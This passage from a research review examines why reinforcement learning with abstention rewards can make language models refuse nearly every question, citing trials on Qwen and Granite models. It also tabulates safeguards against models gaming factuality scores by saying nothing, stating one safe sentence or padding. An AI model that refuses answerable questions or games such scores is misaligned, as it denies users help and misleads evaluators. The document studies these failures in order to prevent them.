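GRPO, a popular training algorithm, has the model attempt each question several times and rescales the rewards by how much they vary across those attempts. When all but one of the attempts are refusals, the rescaled reward depends only on whether the one answer was right, so every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but the effective threshold becomes 50%.

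#### Tests on two models

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using trivia questions. The first token of each reply was a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read the probability of each directly. They tracked 500 questions from outside the training set that the smaller model usually got right.

Within ten training steps, the smaller model's median probability of answering those questions fell from 100% to below 1%. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. All three training runs gave the same result. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

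In a control run with the same questions but no reward signal from the hard ones, the median probability of answering stayed at 100%. The losses on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones.

The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, and for roughly 6,000 steps it answered about one time in 10,000. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, when its answer rate reached a median of 100% but an average of only 65%, which left many questions unanswered. This was only one run, but it shows that the collapse need not be permanent. A developer who stopped training after a few thousand steps would still have had a model that refused nearly everything.

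#### Refusing only after training

The remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment. Because the model always gives an answer and a confidence level during training, the training signal cannot disappear in the same way.

In a simulation using the easy and hard questions above, where the models had a good internal signal of which were which, the penalty-trained model refused every question and scored zero. The model trained to report its confidence got 97% of the best possible score. In the real tests, the share of questions that the smaller model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy.

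This is strong evidence that the collapse can happen, but not that it usually does. Che and colleagues built the training questions to meet the first condition, and both models come from the same family. They tested refusals that begin with a designated token, not ones the models phrase freely. It is also unclear how well the remedy would work when models state their confidence in words.

### When rewarding abstention works

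Other researchers have rewarded abstention without causing a collapse. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned $r$ points, which they varied. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$.

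Each cell for the two models gives the percentage right, wrong and abstained.

| Points for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | – | 46.8, 53.2, – | 67.5, 32.5, – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 55.7, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10.3, 41 |

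With 0.3 points for abstaining, Qwen cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. Granite, under the same rule, ended up answering nothing.

The first of Che and colleagues' conditions fits this pattern well. Granite's original accuracy of 46.8% is below the 50% and 65% thresholds, so answering everything was worse than abstaining. Those are the two rows where it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen's original accuracy of 67.5% is above all four thresholds. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so the match could be partly luck, but a developer could easily check the condition before training.

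Qwen was also fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly. Withholding 41% of its original answers at random would have left about 40% right and 19% wrong, whereas Qwen got 48% right and 10.3% wrong. The training lowered right answers by 19.5 points and wrong answers by 22.2 points, so it was worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.88 times the credit for a right one.

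Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics problems before this training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and the model never learned to abstain. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After that, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

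Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Four of their training runs ended with the model refusing at least 96% of questions. In a fifth run, which followed the published settings and began with a round of ordinary training on examples, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The refusal rate therefore depends on the starting point and the speed of training as well as the reward.

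Che and colleagues discuss two more successes, TruthRL and TIAR, which reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal. Both used a penalty of 1, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose points. This explanation is reasonable, but Che and colleagues did not test it.

### Which safeguard stops which strategy?

Most safeguards stop only some of the ways to exploit a score. A dash means that the safeguard has little or no effect.

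| Safeguard | Say nothing | One safe sentence | Pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score empty answers as zero | Stops it | – | – |
| Penalise answers with few claims | Only if refusals count | Stops it | – |
| F1@K | Stops it | Stops it | – |
| Leave irrelevant claims out of precision | – | – | Removes the gain |
| F1@K on relevant claims only | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Recall from a list of expected facts | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
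| Ask judges whether the reply addresses the request | Stops it | Only with strict judges | Only with strict judges |

F1@K on relevant claims is the easiest safeguard to apply that covers all three, because it needs no list. It does need a filter for repeated claims, since a model can pad its answer by restating a relevant fact. The human audit suggests that today's relevance filters remove many claims they should keep, so the score may unfairly penalize answers that include useful background.

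Scoring against a list of expected facts is harder to game, but on its own it encourages a model to say too much. To test this, Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each prompt eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and listed the important ones that were supported. They then trained the model with rewards for covering the list accurately, for making claims that a second model rated as likely to be true, or for both. The table shows results on Wikipedia-based questions and the share of the trained models' LongFact answers that a judge preferred to the original model's.

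| Reward | Precision | Recall at 32 | F1@32 | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.5% | 66.1% | 51.1% | – |
| Likely truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 42.2% | 36.8% |
| List only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 95.0% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 94.6% |

Rewarding only claims that were likely to be true gave the lowest hallucination rate but the worst answers. The combined reward improved precision without reducing recall. However, the list of facts it uses contains only those the original model could already produce, so the reward can discourage a model from leaving out those facts but can't penalise it for omitting facts it never learned.

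Whichever safeguard a tester chooses, publishing claim counts and abstention rates beside the score helps, as Amatya and colleagues recommend. FAITH's average of 0.4 supported claims per biography makes its 37.4% precision less impressive, and KnowRL's refusal rate of 93% greatly changes how its gain on SimpleQA reads.
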